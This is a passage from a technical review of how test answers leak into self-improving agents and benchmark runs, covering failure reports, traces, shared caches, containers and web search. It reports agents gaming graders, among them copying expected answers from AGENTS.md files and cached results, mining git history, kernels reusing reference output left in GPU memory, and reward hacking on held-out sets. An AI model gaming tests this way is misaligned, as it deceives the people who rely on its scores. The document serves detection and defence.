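Teachers who run automatic graders have the same problem. *VisGrader* (2023) describes a grader for a data visualisation course. Students found brief error messages such as "var a and b are not equal" frustrating, so the course team added the actual and expected results to them. A student might now learn that the axis marks are five years apart when they should be ten.

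Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, divided 46 students into three groups. One group saw which tests had failed, another also saw the expected and actual outputs, and the third saw all of this plus hints. Knowing only which tests had failed did not help students enough and may have encouraged them to game the grader. Adding hints made no measurable difference. The study was small and tested people rather than agents, but it raises the possibility that reporting only which tests failed encourages guessing.

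Copying from a failure report can also be legitimate. Yang and Shi tested such copying on Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions. The solver had to assign each question to one of 12 categories, but the starting prompt didn't name them, so the proposer could learn the names only from failure reports. A simple optimiser reached 37.2 percent on held-out questions. When Yang and Shi told the proposer to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt, the score rose to 85.6 percent, because the held-out questions used the same category names. On a translation task whose starting prompt already listed every label, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

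Likewise, in the airline example, knowing the fee for a Basic fare helps the agent with every later customer who has that fare, but knowing the correct reply to one customer's unusual itinerary does not. If some of the 30 added lines contain general rules, the success rate on new tasks will rise above 70 percent, and the inflation will be less than 30 points.

These arguments justify detailed reports on development items. They are weaker for hidden items, which are meant to measure an edit after the proposer has finished debugging it. If reports on hidden items are brief, the proposer cannot diagnose a type of failure that appears only in the hidden set. The developer can address this by adding new items of that type to the development set, if they can be obtained.

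### Redacting the report

The safest arrangement is to return full reports on development items and only an accept-or-reject decision on hidden ones. If the proposer needs more, the grader can filter what it returns. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes a server that computes detailed scores on hidden data but releases only a summary, such as an overall pass/fail result or a broad score range. Hidden inputs, outputs and errors on individual cases stay on the server.

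*BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web services, tested failure messages that withheld test names, assertions and requests. During development, the agent could call a tool that ran the hidden tests and returned "pass" or "fail", plus the phase in which a failure occurred (build, startup or tests). DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 7 of 56 tasks with the tool and 2 without it. Some of that gain may come from working longer after a failure rather than from the information in the message. In one run, the agent gave up after nine failures, although it still had calls left.

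Error categories allow a little more detail. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, uses complaints that identify the faulty aspect of a response but never the required value. For example, a complaint may indicate that the word count is wrong without giving the limit. If it also included "too long" or "too short", a proposer that can try repeatedly could halve the range each time and find an exact limit among 1,000 possibilities in about ten attempts.

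Graders that run submitted code must also filter what that code prints, including error messages. *Computing with CodeRunner at Coventry University* (2019) describes a setting in teaching software that hides a test's input and output even after submission, so that students cannot write a long if-statement covering every known input. This is a precaution rather than a documented case of extraction.

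A model judge's feedback is harder to redact because it is free text. One solution is to split the work between two models. The judge sees the reference answer and returns only a verdict, while a second model, which never sees the reference, writes the advice. The advice may be less accurate, but it cannot quote the reference.

### Searching edits for expected values

Redaction can fail, so a developer can also look for test content in the edits themselves. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, gives a simple procedure:

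1. Extract every text string and number that the edit adds.
2. Compare them with the strings and numbers in the tests.
3. Inspect each match by hand.

Many matches, such as zero, an empty string or a standard error message, are harmless. An exact expected output or a value found only in the test data is much more suspicious. *HERO* (2026), a prompt optimiser for code generation, automates a similar check and rejects candidate prompts that copy reference answers or details of particular items.

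The search works best for long, distinctive answers. The number 45 could appear in a prompt for many reasons, so a match with item 17 would prove little unless the fare and the cancellation date appeared beside it. A simple search also misses encoded text. The lookup-table compiler stored hashes of the test programs, so a search for their source text would have found nothing, though the stored outputs might still have matched.

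Some edits fit the tests without containing any expected value. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that was changing how a date library converts units of time. The agent noticed that the visible tests set the default conversion factors but expected calendar arithmetic, and it added a special case for those factors. Its written reasoning showed the connection to the tests. *TestJack* accepts such reasoning only as supporting evidence, because an agent may read the tests and still write a general solution.

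Comparing scores can help detect a leak. Shah and Kathrotia recommend watching for a visible pass rate far above the hidden one, but a leak from the hidden set can reverse that gap. In the airline example, the development score stays the same while the hidden score jumps to 100 percent. If the proposer received answers from both sets, both scores could reach 100 percent and there would be no gap. Only items that have never produced a failure report for the proposer would then show that the true success rate is still 70 percent.

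## Logs and traces fed back into self-improving agents

Unlike a failure report, which describes only the verdict, a trace records the whole attempt. Self-improving agents pass traces to the proposer so that it has a better chance of finding the decision that made the attempt fail.

The gate also produces traces. In the airline example, each check of an edit runs the solver on all 100 hidden items and writes a trace of each to disk, about 30 of them from failures. The gate needs only the number of passes. If the traces are saved in a folder the proposer reads, a single check exposes the text of the entire hidden set. The risk in each method therefore depends mostly on which items' traces it gives the proposer.

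### GEPA and its two sets of items

GEPA is the prompt optimiser that copied an answer key into a research agent's prompt in the experiment by Lumer and colleagues. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the training data into feedback items and validation items. The optimiser keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a small batch of feedback items. Store the traces, the scores and any text from the grader, such as compiler errors or failed rubric criteria.
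3. Show a language model the prompt and these records. The model works out which instructions helped or hurt, then rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and drop it if the score does not improve.
5. Otherwise, score it on all validation items and add it to the pool with a note of its parent.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation items. These items therefore act as the hidden test set, and the feedback items act as the development set. The model that rewrites the prompt receives traces only from the feedback items.

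The validation scores still influence the search before it ends. GEPA stores each candidate's score on each validation item and looks for prompts that score best on at least one. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that, after GEPA removes redundant candidates, a prompt's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the number of validation items on which it ties for best. A prompt that is the only one to solve an unusual hidden item can therefore have many descendants. The rewriting model is never shown which item it was, so the information leaks through scores rather than text.

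GEPA's feedback function has access to reference answers and unit tests, and developers can add written explanations from human graders. If the examples used for feedback overlap with the hidden test set, hidden text can enter the feedback.

One of GEPA's published prompts shows how an edited prompt can keep content from individual items. It gives general advice on writing search queries for a question-answering system and includes the sample query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which very probably comes from a feedback item. The example affects the evaluation only if a validation or test question covers the same fact.

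### Meta-Harness and its archive

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer far more material. Each configuration the system has tried has its own directory containing its code, scores and traces. The proposer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, searches these directories with ordinary command-line tools and chooses which files to open. It then writes a new configuration, which the system evaluates and adds to the archive. A typical run tests about 60 configurations in 20 rounds.

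One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records. Lee and colleagues estimate the figure for GEPA at roughly 8,000. In one run, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round, and 40 percent of those files were traces.

All these traces come from a *search set*, which serves as the development set. The system chooses configurations by their search-set scores, with no hidden gate, and runs a separate test only at the end, so the proposer never sees test results.

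Lee and colleagues also had to keep test problems from reaching the solver. In their mathematics experiment, it could look up examples in a collection of at least 500,000 solved problems, which could have included the test problems. They removed duplicates and checked that no test problem's opening text had an exact match in the collection. The text match alone would have missed a reworded problem, but they also inspected the top search results by hand.

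Lee and colleagues' experiment on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, used the same tasks for search and final evaluation, so the proposer could read traces of every item that counted towards the published score. They acknowledge this, but argue that other teams also tune their agents on the benchmark and that setting some tasks aside would have weakened the search too much. They checked for copied content by reading the resulting configurations and searching them for task-specific strings.

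The winning edit looks general. It adds a step before the solver starts that collects a short description of the machine, including the available programming languages and the files in the working directory. With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate was 76.4 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for the agent the search built on. A copied answer is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but a string search cannot rule out luck, and 1.7 points amounts to one or two of the 89 tasks.

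An archive can also carry information from one run to the next. In the tenth round, the proposer cited a lesson from a separate, earlier search. If that search had split the tasks differently, its development traces could have described items in the current hidden test set. To reuse an archive safely, a developer has to keep the same split or remove the records of any newly hidden items.

*HERO* describes repeating the method on four other benchmarks with stricter limits on access. The proposer could use read-only diagnostic tools but could not open the evaluation examples or reference labels during the search.

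### Self-Harness and its summaries

The proposer in *Self-Harness* receives summaries instead of an archive. For each failed development task, the system records what the grader rejected, which agent behaviour was involved and how it contributed to the failure. It groups failures only if all three match. The proposer receives each group's size, representative tasks, common symptoms and grader evidence. It also receives examples of successful behaviour to preserve and summaries of earlier edits.

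The evidence given to the proposer excludes traces of hidden tasks. But in Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm, a single evaluation step runs both the development and hidden tasks, and only the definition of the stored records limits them to development tasks. If a programmer forgot that restriction, the proposer would also see failures on hidden tasks. The summaries of earlier edits could also leak hidden scores if they included the gate's measurements.

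On Terminal-Bench 2, the percentage of tasks passed changed as follows:

| Model | Development, before | Development, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 | 36.0 | 23.8 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5 | 47.7 | 57.0 | 42.9 | 57.1 |

The proposer read only development traces, but for two of the three models the hidden score rose more than the development score, which is hard to explain by copied content. The size of the hidden gains is less certain, because the gate used the same hidden tasks to choose edits. Zhang and colleagues report that both scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark they tried. A gate that rejects any edit that lowers either score makes this result likely even if some edits are useless.

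### Notes that the solver carries with it

Some methods leave the program unchanged and let the agent write notes for its next attempt. In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the agent reflects on past attempts and maintains a growing playbook of advice, which the solver loads with each new task.

Lee and colleagues compared ACE with their own system, *Meta-Harness*, on text classification. The model receives labelled examples one at a time, updates its memory after each, and is then tested on separate examples. ACE's notes come from the labelled development examples, so the test stays hidden. They added an average of about 50,800 tokens to each question, enough space for many complete examples. The configuration that *Meta-Harness* found added 11,400 tokens and was more accurate on the test, at 48.6 percent against 40.9 percent for ACE.

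Hidden items enter the memory if the solver can write to it during a gate check and receives the correct answers afterwards. Suppose the airline agent gets item 17 wrong and then notes that the fee was 45 euros. The first score for item 17 is still fair, because the note did not exist yet. At the next check, the solver attempts the same item with the answer in its memory. The simplest defence is to freeze the memory before each check and delete anything the solver writes during the check.

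### The AGENTS.md file on Terminal-Bench 2

On March 30, 2026, the coding agent ForgeCode, using Claude Opus 4.6, led the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard with a pass rate of 81.8 percent. In April, Stein, Brown and colleagues reported in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that ForgeCode had passed two of the tasks using answers from a file named AGENTS.md.

Coding agents commonly use a file with this name for project instructions. ForgeCode loaded it automatically from the working directory into the solver's prompt. The file was not part of the official task definitions.

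One task asked which embedding model (a model that converts text into lists of numbers) had the highest average score on a Scandinavian leaderboard as of August 2025. AGENTS.md included the trial identifier of an earlier attempt at this task. According to the file, that attempt received a reward of 0.0 because its answer was `jealk/TTC-L2V-supervised-2` "instead of the expected `GritLM/GritLM-7B`".

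In all four runs that passed the task, the solver first searched the leaderboard, its archived copies and the underlying results, but found no evidence for the answer it later gave. It then read AGENTS.md and submitted `GritLM/GritLM-7B`. To verify the answer, it searched AGENTS.md for the same name and reported a match.

The other task was to work out from 10,000 rows of data which variables in a network influence which others. The correct answer has six links. None of the five passing runs analysed the data to find them. The solver wrote that it would use the "known correct DAG from guidelines" (a DAG is a diagram of such links) and listed all six. ForgeCode had loaded AGENTS.md silently, so the traces do not show its text in these runs, and the evidence that the answer came from that file is the solver's remark and the missing analysis.

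Of ForgeCode's 364 successful traces, 110 mentioned AGENTS.md or "project guidelines". Many of these files seem to have contained ordinary advice, such as how to install a library, so a mention alone does not show a leak. Stein and colleagues confirmed nine cases, the groups of four and five runs just described. They also estimated that ForgeCode would lose first place without these files.

The two published accounts differ on who put the answers in the file. Stein and colleagues say the developer injected the file, and they call the case developer cheating. They worked from the submitted traces and knew of no public copy of the files. The Terminal-Bench team instead reports that ForgeCode's agent begins by writing an AGENTS.md file, and that in several instances it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team changed those trials' scores to zero.

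The team's rules do not make clear whether the submitter or the agent was responsible. They define cheating as something the submitter does and count an agent's search for online solutions as reward hacking. The team listed ForgeCode under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking.

A download could easily explain the correct answer, since the benchmark is public, but it explains the note about the failed run less well. A published solution would not normally include the identifier, reward and wrong answer of one particular trial, so the note's writer probably had a record of that trial. The writer could have been a developer, an automated improvement process or the agent itself, and neither account identifies which. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code and suspected that the score depended on unpublished components. That would fit an extra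 preparation step, but it does not show who wrote the file.

After a failure, a reflective proposer would naturally write a note on what went wrong and what the grader expected. Such a note is useful when the failed task comes from the development set, but it gives away the answer when the task comes from the hidden test set.

### PROCTOR

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, tries to prevent such notes by limiting what the proposer receives. An *orchestrator* runs the evaluations, stores the records and applies the edits. Three language models advise it: the Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher. They have no tools or file access, start afresh each round and see only the text that the orchestrator sends them. A round works like this:

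1. The Critic receives the current prompt and the failed development cases, and diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest new prompt text.
2. The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small edit.
3. The orchestrator checks the edit against fixed rules, which normally allow at most two changed instructions and one new example. None of the models can overrule a rejection.
4. The Teacher reviews the edit, looking among other things for signs that it memorises individual cases.
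5. The orchestrator applies the edit and runs the evaluation again. It keeps the edit if the development pass rate has not fallen.

The orchestrator splits the cases into a hidden part and a visible part once, before the first round. Both parts have the same proportion of cases that initially pass. After each round, the orchestrator reads only the hidden part's pass rate, not the individual failures. Because the pass rate serves only as an alarm, the proposer cannot infer hidden results from which edits are kept, as it could in *Self-Harness*. The orchestrator is the weak point because it can open every file. If it mistakenly sent the Critic a hidden failure, the limits on the other three models would not prevent the leak.

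PROCTOR also restricts copying from development cases. The Teacher rejects an edit that repeats about ten or more consecutive words from a case or contains an identifier found in only one case. New examples must use placeholders for names and dates, describe an invented situation and state the general principle behind it.

Rules that contain specific numbers are harder to judge. Wahi's test is whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the evaluation. A contract limit taken from a professional standard passes, but the same limit, worded identically, fails if the proposer inferred it from three failed cases.

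The main evidence comes from a suite of 100 contract-editing cases, 81 for development and 19 hidden. The development pass rate rose by 11.1 points and the hidden one by 10.5. Wahi thinks this similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the gains amount to nine more passes among the development cases and only two among the hidden ones. Each rate comes from a single run, and repeating an unchanged evaluation typically moved the result by up to one case. None of PROCTOR's safeguards rejected anything during this run, so the run does not show how well they work.

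The other hidden sets are smaller, most with four to eight cases, so one case changes the score by 12 to 25 points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no hidden set. The specification in the appendix limits hidden sets to eight cases, which is inconsistent with the 19 in the main result. Wahi cannot release the system because it runs on private infrastructure, so other researchers can rebuild the design but cannot check the numbers.

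### What rich traces are worth

Lee and colleagues measured the value of traces by giving the proposer different records in their text-classification task. With only code and scores, the median configuration reached 34.6 percent accuracy and the best reached 41.3 percent. Adding summaries written by a language model changed these figures to 34.9 and 38.7 percent. With full traces, they were 50.0 and 56.7 percent.

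This is a large advantage, but some of it may not carry over to new items. Lee and colleagues list the same figures for the full system in a comparison of search-set accuracies, so the figures appear to come from items whose traces the proposer had read. On nine datasets not used in the search, the chosen configuration averaged 73.1 percent, compared with 70.2 for ACE. The system as a whole therefore found improvements that generalize, but this result does not show how much the traces contributed.

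The summaries helped very little in this experiment, which is discouraging for the idea of removing test content by summarising the traces. However, the gains in *Self-Harness* suggest that well-structured summaries can work on other tasks.

More feedback can also make overfitting worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, reports on thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly optimised code. The agents had access to one set of evaluations, and the researchers held out another. The visible score improved but the held-out score did not in 73.8 percent of optimisations on KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, and in 46.8 percent on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The proportion of such cases rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

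The study counts all these cases as reward hacking, but the outcome alone is not enough to tell a deliberate exploit from overfitting or a lucky score. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 points in some cases. It did not consistently help on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it made the problem worse.

The researchers could see the gap only because no traces from the held-out set went back into the loop.

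As with failure reports, the safe arrangement is to pass on full traces of development items only. But each hidden item leaves the agent one fewer to learn from. On Terminal-Bench 2, reserving 30 of the 89 tasks would leave 59 for development. With one attempt per task, a pass rate of 75 percent on the hidden 30 would have a standard error of about 8 points, far more than the 1.7 points that Lee and colleagues gained. They were understandably reluctant to split the benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues did split it and still found useful edits. A team that does not split the benchmark can still search for good configurations, but it should describe the final result as a development score.

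### Tracing an answer to its source

The records that create the risk of a leak can also help find one. A *lineage record* shows which configuration an edit started from, what it changed and what evidence the proposer had. GEPA stores the parent of each prompt, and *Meta-Harness* keeps the code and traces of every configuration. *Self-Harness* requires the proposer to state which failure each edit addresses, which part it changes, its expected effect and what it might break.

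Suppose the airline agent's prompt contains the sentence "A Basic fare cancelled three days ahead costs 45 euros." A developer can find the first version of the prompt with this sentence and check the records that the proposer had in that round. If a fare table in the development material gives the fee, the sentence is legitimate. If the fee appears only in a trace of item 17, it came from the hidden set. A developer needs such a check to apply Wahi's distinction between a rule from a standard and the same rule inferred from test cases, because the wording alone doesn't show where the rule came from.

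The proposer's own explanation of an edit may leave out the real source, so a log kept by the surrounding software is more reliable. Lee and colleagues recorded every file that their proposer opened. When a proposer reads 82 files in a round, the log cannot show which of them led to the edit, but it can show whether any came from a hidden item, and one such file is enough to prove a leak.

Developers can also search the memory files for expected values, as with edits, or for wording typical of failure notes, such as "expected", "instead of", a reward value or a trial identifier. The ForgeCode file contained all of these. Searching for such wording does not require the hidden answers, but it also finds legitimate notes about development failures, so someone has to check which set each item belongs to.

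If the memory file is missing, the solver's traces may still refer to it. Stein and colleagues found the ForgeCode case with Meerkat, a program that groups similar traces and uses a language model to look for suspicious ones. Its results depended heavily on which model it used. Claude Opus 4.6 identified both tasks with one false alarm, GPT-5.4 identified only the network task with three false alarms, and GPT-5.4-mini identified neither and raised four false alarms. Some traces were incomplete, and silently loaded files left few signs in them. A simple search for `GritLM/GritLM-7B` would probably have exposed the first leak if ForgeCode's traces had included the exact text of every file loaded into the prompt.

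## Caches and leftovers shared between runs

An archive of traces carries information between runs because a developer set it up to do so. Runs also leave behind things that nobody intended to pass on, such as result files, installed packages and the contents of memory. The leak takes three steps:

1. A run on hidden items writes something to a store.
2. The store outlives the run.
3. A later solver or proposer reads it.

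The old results file in the airline example leaked 12 answers in this way, after an edit added an instruction for the solver to look in its working directory. Leftovers can also favour an edit that has nothing to do with files, because of the order of the gate's tests. Suppose the gate tests the current configuration first and the edited one second, in the same directory, and both solvers always check for earlier results. The first solver finds nothing, scores 70 and leaves a file with some of the expected answers. The second solver finds the file and scores 82. The gate accepts the edit, and would have accepted almost any other. If the software empties the directory between rounds but not between the two runs, the same thing happens in every round.

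### Cached results in PROCTOR's early runs

Wahi observed such a leak before PROCTOR had a sandbox. The solvers could use file tools, and their working directories contained cached results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. In one recorded attempt, the solver spent eleven steps on ordinary analysis, found the task ambiguous and looked through its directory. It opened a cached results file, found the expected answer to its case and wrote, "We will output this exact string."

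For comparison, Wahi ran the same skills in a sandbox without the cached files or the file tools. The numbers of passes in the last column follow from the published percentages:

| Suite | Cases | Passed with cache and tools | Passed without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 47 | 32 (68.1%) |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 17 | 6 (35.3%) |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 17 | 12 (70.6%) |
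| Template completeness | 18 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 19 | 15 (78.9%) |
| Policy placement | 9 | 9 | 8 (88.9%) |

In total, 39 of the 127 passes disappeared, far more than the usual variation between repeated runs.

The size of the leak is less certain than its existence, because the comparison removed the solver's file tools along with its access to the cached files. Some solvers may have used the tools for legitimate work, such as opening reference material. After the tools were removed, the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file first, and four cases timed out until Wahi put an overriding instruction at the top of that section. In a suite of 17 cases, four timeouts would lower the pass rate by 24 points even if the solver understood contracts as well as before. A third run, with the tools but without the cached files, would show how much of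 the difference came from the cache.

The recorded attempt shows that the copying happened, and the solvers also passed a faulty case that no genuine analysis could pass.

A perfect score also disables the improvement loop. The Critic has no failures to diagnose, and a gate that rejects only edits that lower the pass rate will accept any edit as long as the solver can still find the file.

Coding agents can find the same kind of leftover in git, which records successive versions of a codebase. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history from previous trials. If an earlier solver saved its solution as a new version, restoring the original files does not remove it from the history.

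The people who build a benchmark can also leave answers behind. In November 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, reported that its agents had found the solution to a task from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The solution was in a configuration file that the agents could read in the task environment.

### Reference answers in GPU memory

Memory can hold an answer after the program that computed it has finished. The task in KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-processor (GPU) code, is to write a faster version of a given program. The grader compares the output of this new version, called a *kernel*, with that of a reference. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench did not clear the reference answers from GPU memory, so a kernel could get the correct result by reading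 beyond its own part of the memory.

A kernel can even pass without reading anything. The reference program writes the correct output to a block of memory, then releases the block without erasing it. When the submitted kernel requests an output block of the same size, the memory manager allocates the same block. If the kernel then does nothing, the block still holds the correct output when the grader checks it. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, lists this trick among common exploits.

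METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) contains a probable example. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, inspected its agents' solutions by hand and removed one that was far too fast. It believes the kernel had been given the block of memory that held the reference output. The agent may not have cheated deliberately, since the command involved is a standard way to request memory without clearing it.

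An automatic search would have ranked this kernel highly because it did nothing and so finished almost instantly. METR's agent made up to 300 attempts per problem and chose starting points for new attempts by their speed, so a misleadingly fast time could have influenced many later attempts.

The Stanford lab recommends checking results against the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question. The calculation therefore needs at least

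$$\frac{137 \times 10^{9}}{990 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.000138 \text{ seconds},$$

or 0.138 milliseconds. Any faster result is wrong, wherever the answer came from. The check is less useful against a kernel that copies the reference output in a simple task, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. An honest kernel for that task also spends most of its time reading and writing memory, so the copy takes about as long.

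Another remedy is to run the submitted kernel before the reference. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) recount that Kevin, a project that used reinforcement learning to generate GPU kernels, also encountered reused reference outputs, and that its developers switched the test software to this order. The kernel then has no reference output to reuse, unless an earlier test left one.

### Files computed from test data

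A leftover can carry test information even if it contains no task text or answers. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project to recognise songs in live concert recordings. Each data row contained a pair of performances. No pair appeared in both the training and test data, but a single performance could, as part of two different pairs. The project then computed further files from this leaky split.

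Under Meiklejohn's rule, a derived file inherits the role of its sources. If test recordings help determine how a program rescales its measurements, the file of rescaled measurements contains test information. The same is true of a threshold chosen from results that include test items, or a list of candidates ranked by test performance.

The project eventually deleted 1,120 derived files, mostly audio features and summaries of individual tracks. That number doesn't measure the leak, because some of the files came from a second analysis that used an invalid rule for identifying improvised passages, and the surviving records don't assign every file to one problem or the other.

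Contaminated data passed one of the project's integrity checks. The check compared a stored value with one recomputed from a cached baseline, and the two matched. But both came from the same contaminated computation, so the match showed only that the files were consistent with each other.

The amount that derived data reveals about the hidden items varies widely. Suppose the airline agent transfers a customer to a human when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the developer picks the best of ten thresholds using all the items, including the hidden ones. The settings file then contains one number, which no search for copied answers would flag. But a choice among ten values carries at most 3.3 bits, so it probably inflates the score only slightly. A cached index of every hidden question and its correct resolution would reveal almost everything.

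Deleting the files also doesn't undo decisions already made with them. If the developer deletes the results of the threshold comparison but keeps the winning threshold, the configuration still contains information from those results. Meiklejohn adds that such a decision compromises the data only for claims it influenced. The developer can still use the same recordings for debugging or for an unrelated question.

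### Search queries that became web pages

An evaluator can delete files on its own machines, but a solver with web access also leaves traces elsewhere. Anthropic described this in a March 2026 post about BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on that post, explains that some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for each search query, with the query in its web address. When a solver searches such a site, search engines can index the resulting page, and a later solver working on the same question may find it.

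Even when these pages contain no answer, they can preserve an earlier solver's guesses and the ways it broke the question into parts. One agent recognised the pages as query trails from other AI agents and noted that they were "NOT actual content matches".

It is unclear whether the traces affect scores. The commentary suggests that they could draw later solvers towards the same queries, but notes that Anthropic's post gives too little detail to tell whether this happened. A reader asked in reply how an agent would benefit from knowing that another had made the same search. An earlier guess could save a solver time, or mislead it if the guess was bad. The solver might also infer from the traces that its question comes from a test. There is much stronger evidence that solvers benefit from published answers, which are a separate problem.

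Pages that websites create in response to search queries are hard to remove because they belong to other companies, and each new evaluation can add more. Anthropic found that blocking individual web addresses was not enough. The commentary proposes looking for a benchmark's questions on such sites before the benchmark is released and after each evaluation. It also suggests sending searches through an environment that cannot write to the public web, but this would be difficult with a live website because the query itself makes the site create the page.

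Runs can also share information while they are in progress. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through a shared service in July.

### Containers that are only partly clean

Many evaluations run each solver in a container, a self-contained software environment that can be discarded after the run. Some services reuse containers to save time. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of agents on scientific tasks, ran its jobs on the cloud service Modal. When Modal reused a container, it cleared the working directory but kept the installed packages, the temporary files folder and the administrator's home folder. The jobs also shared the storage that held the results.

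The command logs contain two cases in which an agent listed directory contents, but no sign that any agent read another run's results. Agents installed packages in 90 runs, and a later job in the same container could have reused them, saving setup time within its 35-minute limit. The study did not record which jobs shared a container, so nobody can check whether this happened.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that work over several sessions, discarded its first run after an audit found inadequate isolation. One baseline scored about 0.73 before the fix and 0.59 in an early table from isolated runs. The drop suggests that the first score was inflated, but the early figures were unstable and the table from isolated runs has since been replaced. The paper uses these scores only for diagnosis and does not claim that any agent read hidden files.

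In both studies, the environment allowed a leak, but there is no evidence that one occurred. Showing that a leftover changed the results requires comparing runs with and without it.

### Comparing cold and warm runs

A *cold run* starts with every store empty. A *warm run* uses the same configuration and items but keeps what an earlier run left behind. If the leftovers have no effect, the two scores should differ only by chance.

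Suppose the airline agent passes 70 of the 100 hidden items in the cold run and 82 in the warm one, with 14 items changing from fail to pass and 2 from pass to fail. If chance alone caused the changes, each direction would be equally likely, and the probability of at least 14 improvements among the 16 changes would be about 0.2 percent. The leftovers therefore almost certainly helped. A leak that added only two or three passes would take many repeated runs to detect.

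A warm run may score higher because packages were already installed, rather than because test content leaked. To help separate these explanations, the developer can do a second warm run, filling the stores by running the development items before testing the hidden ones. If the score rises only after an earlier run on the hidden items, the leftovers probably contain information about those items. If it rises equally after either run, saved setup time is the more likely cause.

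Comparing a normal run with a cold run detects leaks only through the caches and folders that the developer remembers to empty. If both runs read the same forgotten folder, they will get the same inflated score, so the cold run should use a new machine or container. The comparison also misses slow leaks, such as a query page that a search engine indexes weeks later.

Shuffling the order of the items can help reveal leaks within a run. If solvers share an environment, those that start later can use what earlier ones left, which can raise the pass rate in the second half. In a fixed order, the later items might just be easier. With a new random order for each run, the halves should be equally hard on average. One run of 100 items is a weak test because the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 9 points, but several runs together can reveal a trend.

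The gate should also vary which configuration it tests first, so that leftovers don't consistently favour the edited version. Individual decisions can still be wrong, because only a clean start for each configuration removes the advantage.

Logs can show how information passed from one run to another. CAISI used a language model to search its transcripts for cheating and had people confirm the successful cases, though it warns that the search may have missed some. A log should also identify the container and record every cache entry the run read.

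### Starting clean

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks includes the basic rule of clearing all old data and state before each new task. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) applies this rule to tests of agents' memory. Each run starts from a copy of the same frozen workspace. The agent may save notes during a first conversation and read them in a follow-up. After the follow-up, the software discards or restores the workspace. Parallel runs use separate copies, so notes pass only between those two conversations.

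Starting each run from a frozen copy also saves setup time. A developer can install the necessary packages before making the copy, so every run starts with them.

Leaving hidden material out of the solver's environment is safer than telling the solver not to read it. *Collider-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce particle-physics analyses, gives each agent a fresh workspace without the reference results, the grading code or files from earlier runs. *DreamBench-SWE* now does much the same, but its hidden files remain on the computer that hosts the containers. According to the paper, a folder shared with the container for debugging could expose them again.

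A clean start can fail if a program from the previous run is still writing. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) examines what benchmarks document about such cases. For example, TAU-bench resets its database between runs, but the description of a benchmark with a simulated company intranet omits what happens to unfinished processes before scoring. Stopping all processes before saving the score and discarding the environment prevents them from writing into the next run.

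If a cache is too useful to delete after every run, the *cache key*, the label under which the software stores and finds an entry, should include the data split. Suppose the airline agent can look up similar past cases and their correct resolutions, and the key is only the text of the customer's question. When the solver attempts item 17 a second time, it finds the stored resolution. If the key also contains the split and the run, the software can restrict each lookup to entries the run is allowed to use. Under Meiklejohn's rule, any entry computed partly from hidden items belongs to the hidden split.

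Cache keys control only lookups that go through the cache software. Wahi's solvers found their answers by listing a directory, which no key would have prevented. Hidden entries therefore also need storage that neither the solver nor the proposer can open.

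## Finding published test items by web search

Emptying caches removes only what earlier runs left on the developer's machines. A solver that can search the web may still find copies of test items that other people have published on dataset hosts, in papers, on exam-preparation sites and in forums. This is called search-time contamination.

### From the task text to the answer

This leak doesn't require any intention to cheat. A web tool usually offers two operations. A *search* returns a ranked list of links with short extracts, and a *visit* opens one page and returns its text. The leak takes four steps:

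1. The solver builds a query from the wording of the task.
2. The search engine returns a page with the same wording.
3. The solver visits the page.
4. The page gives the answer beside the question, and the solver adopts it.

Test questions are often long and specific, which makes the second step likely. A page that repeats the description of one patient word for word will probably rank above a general article on the disease.

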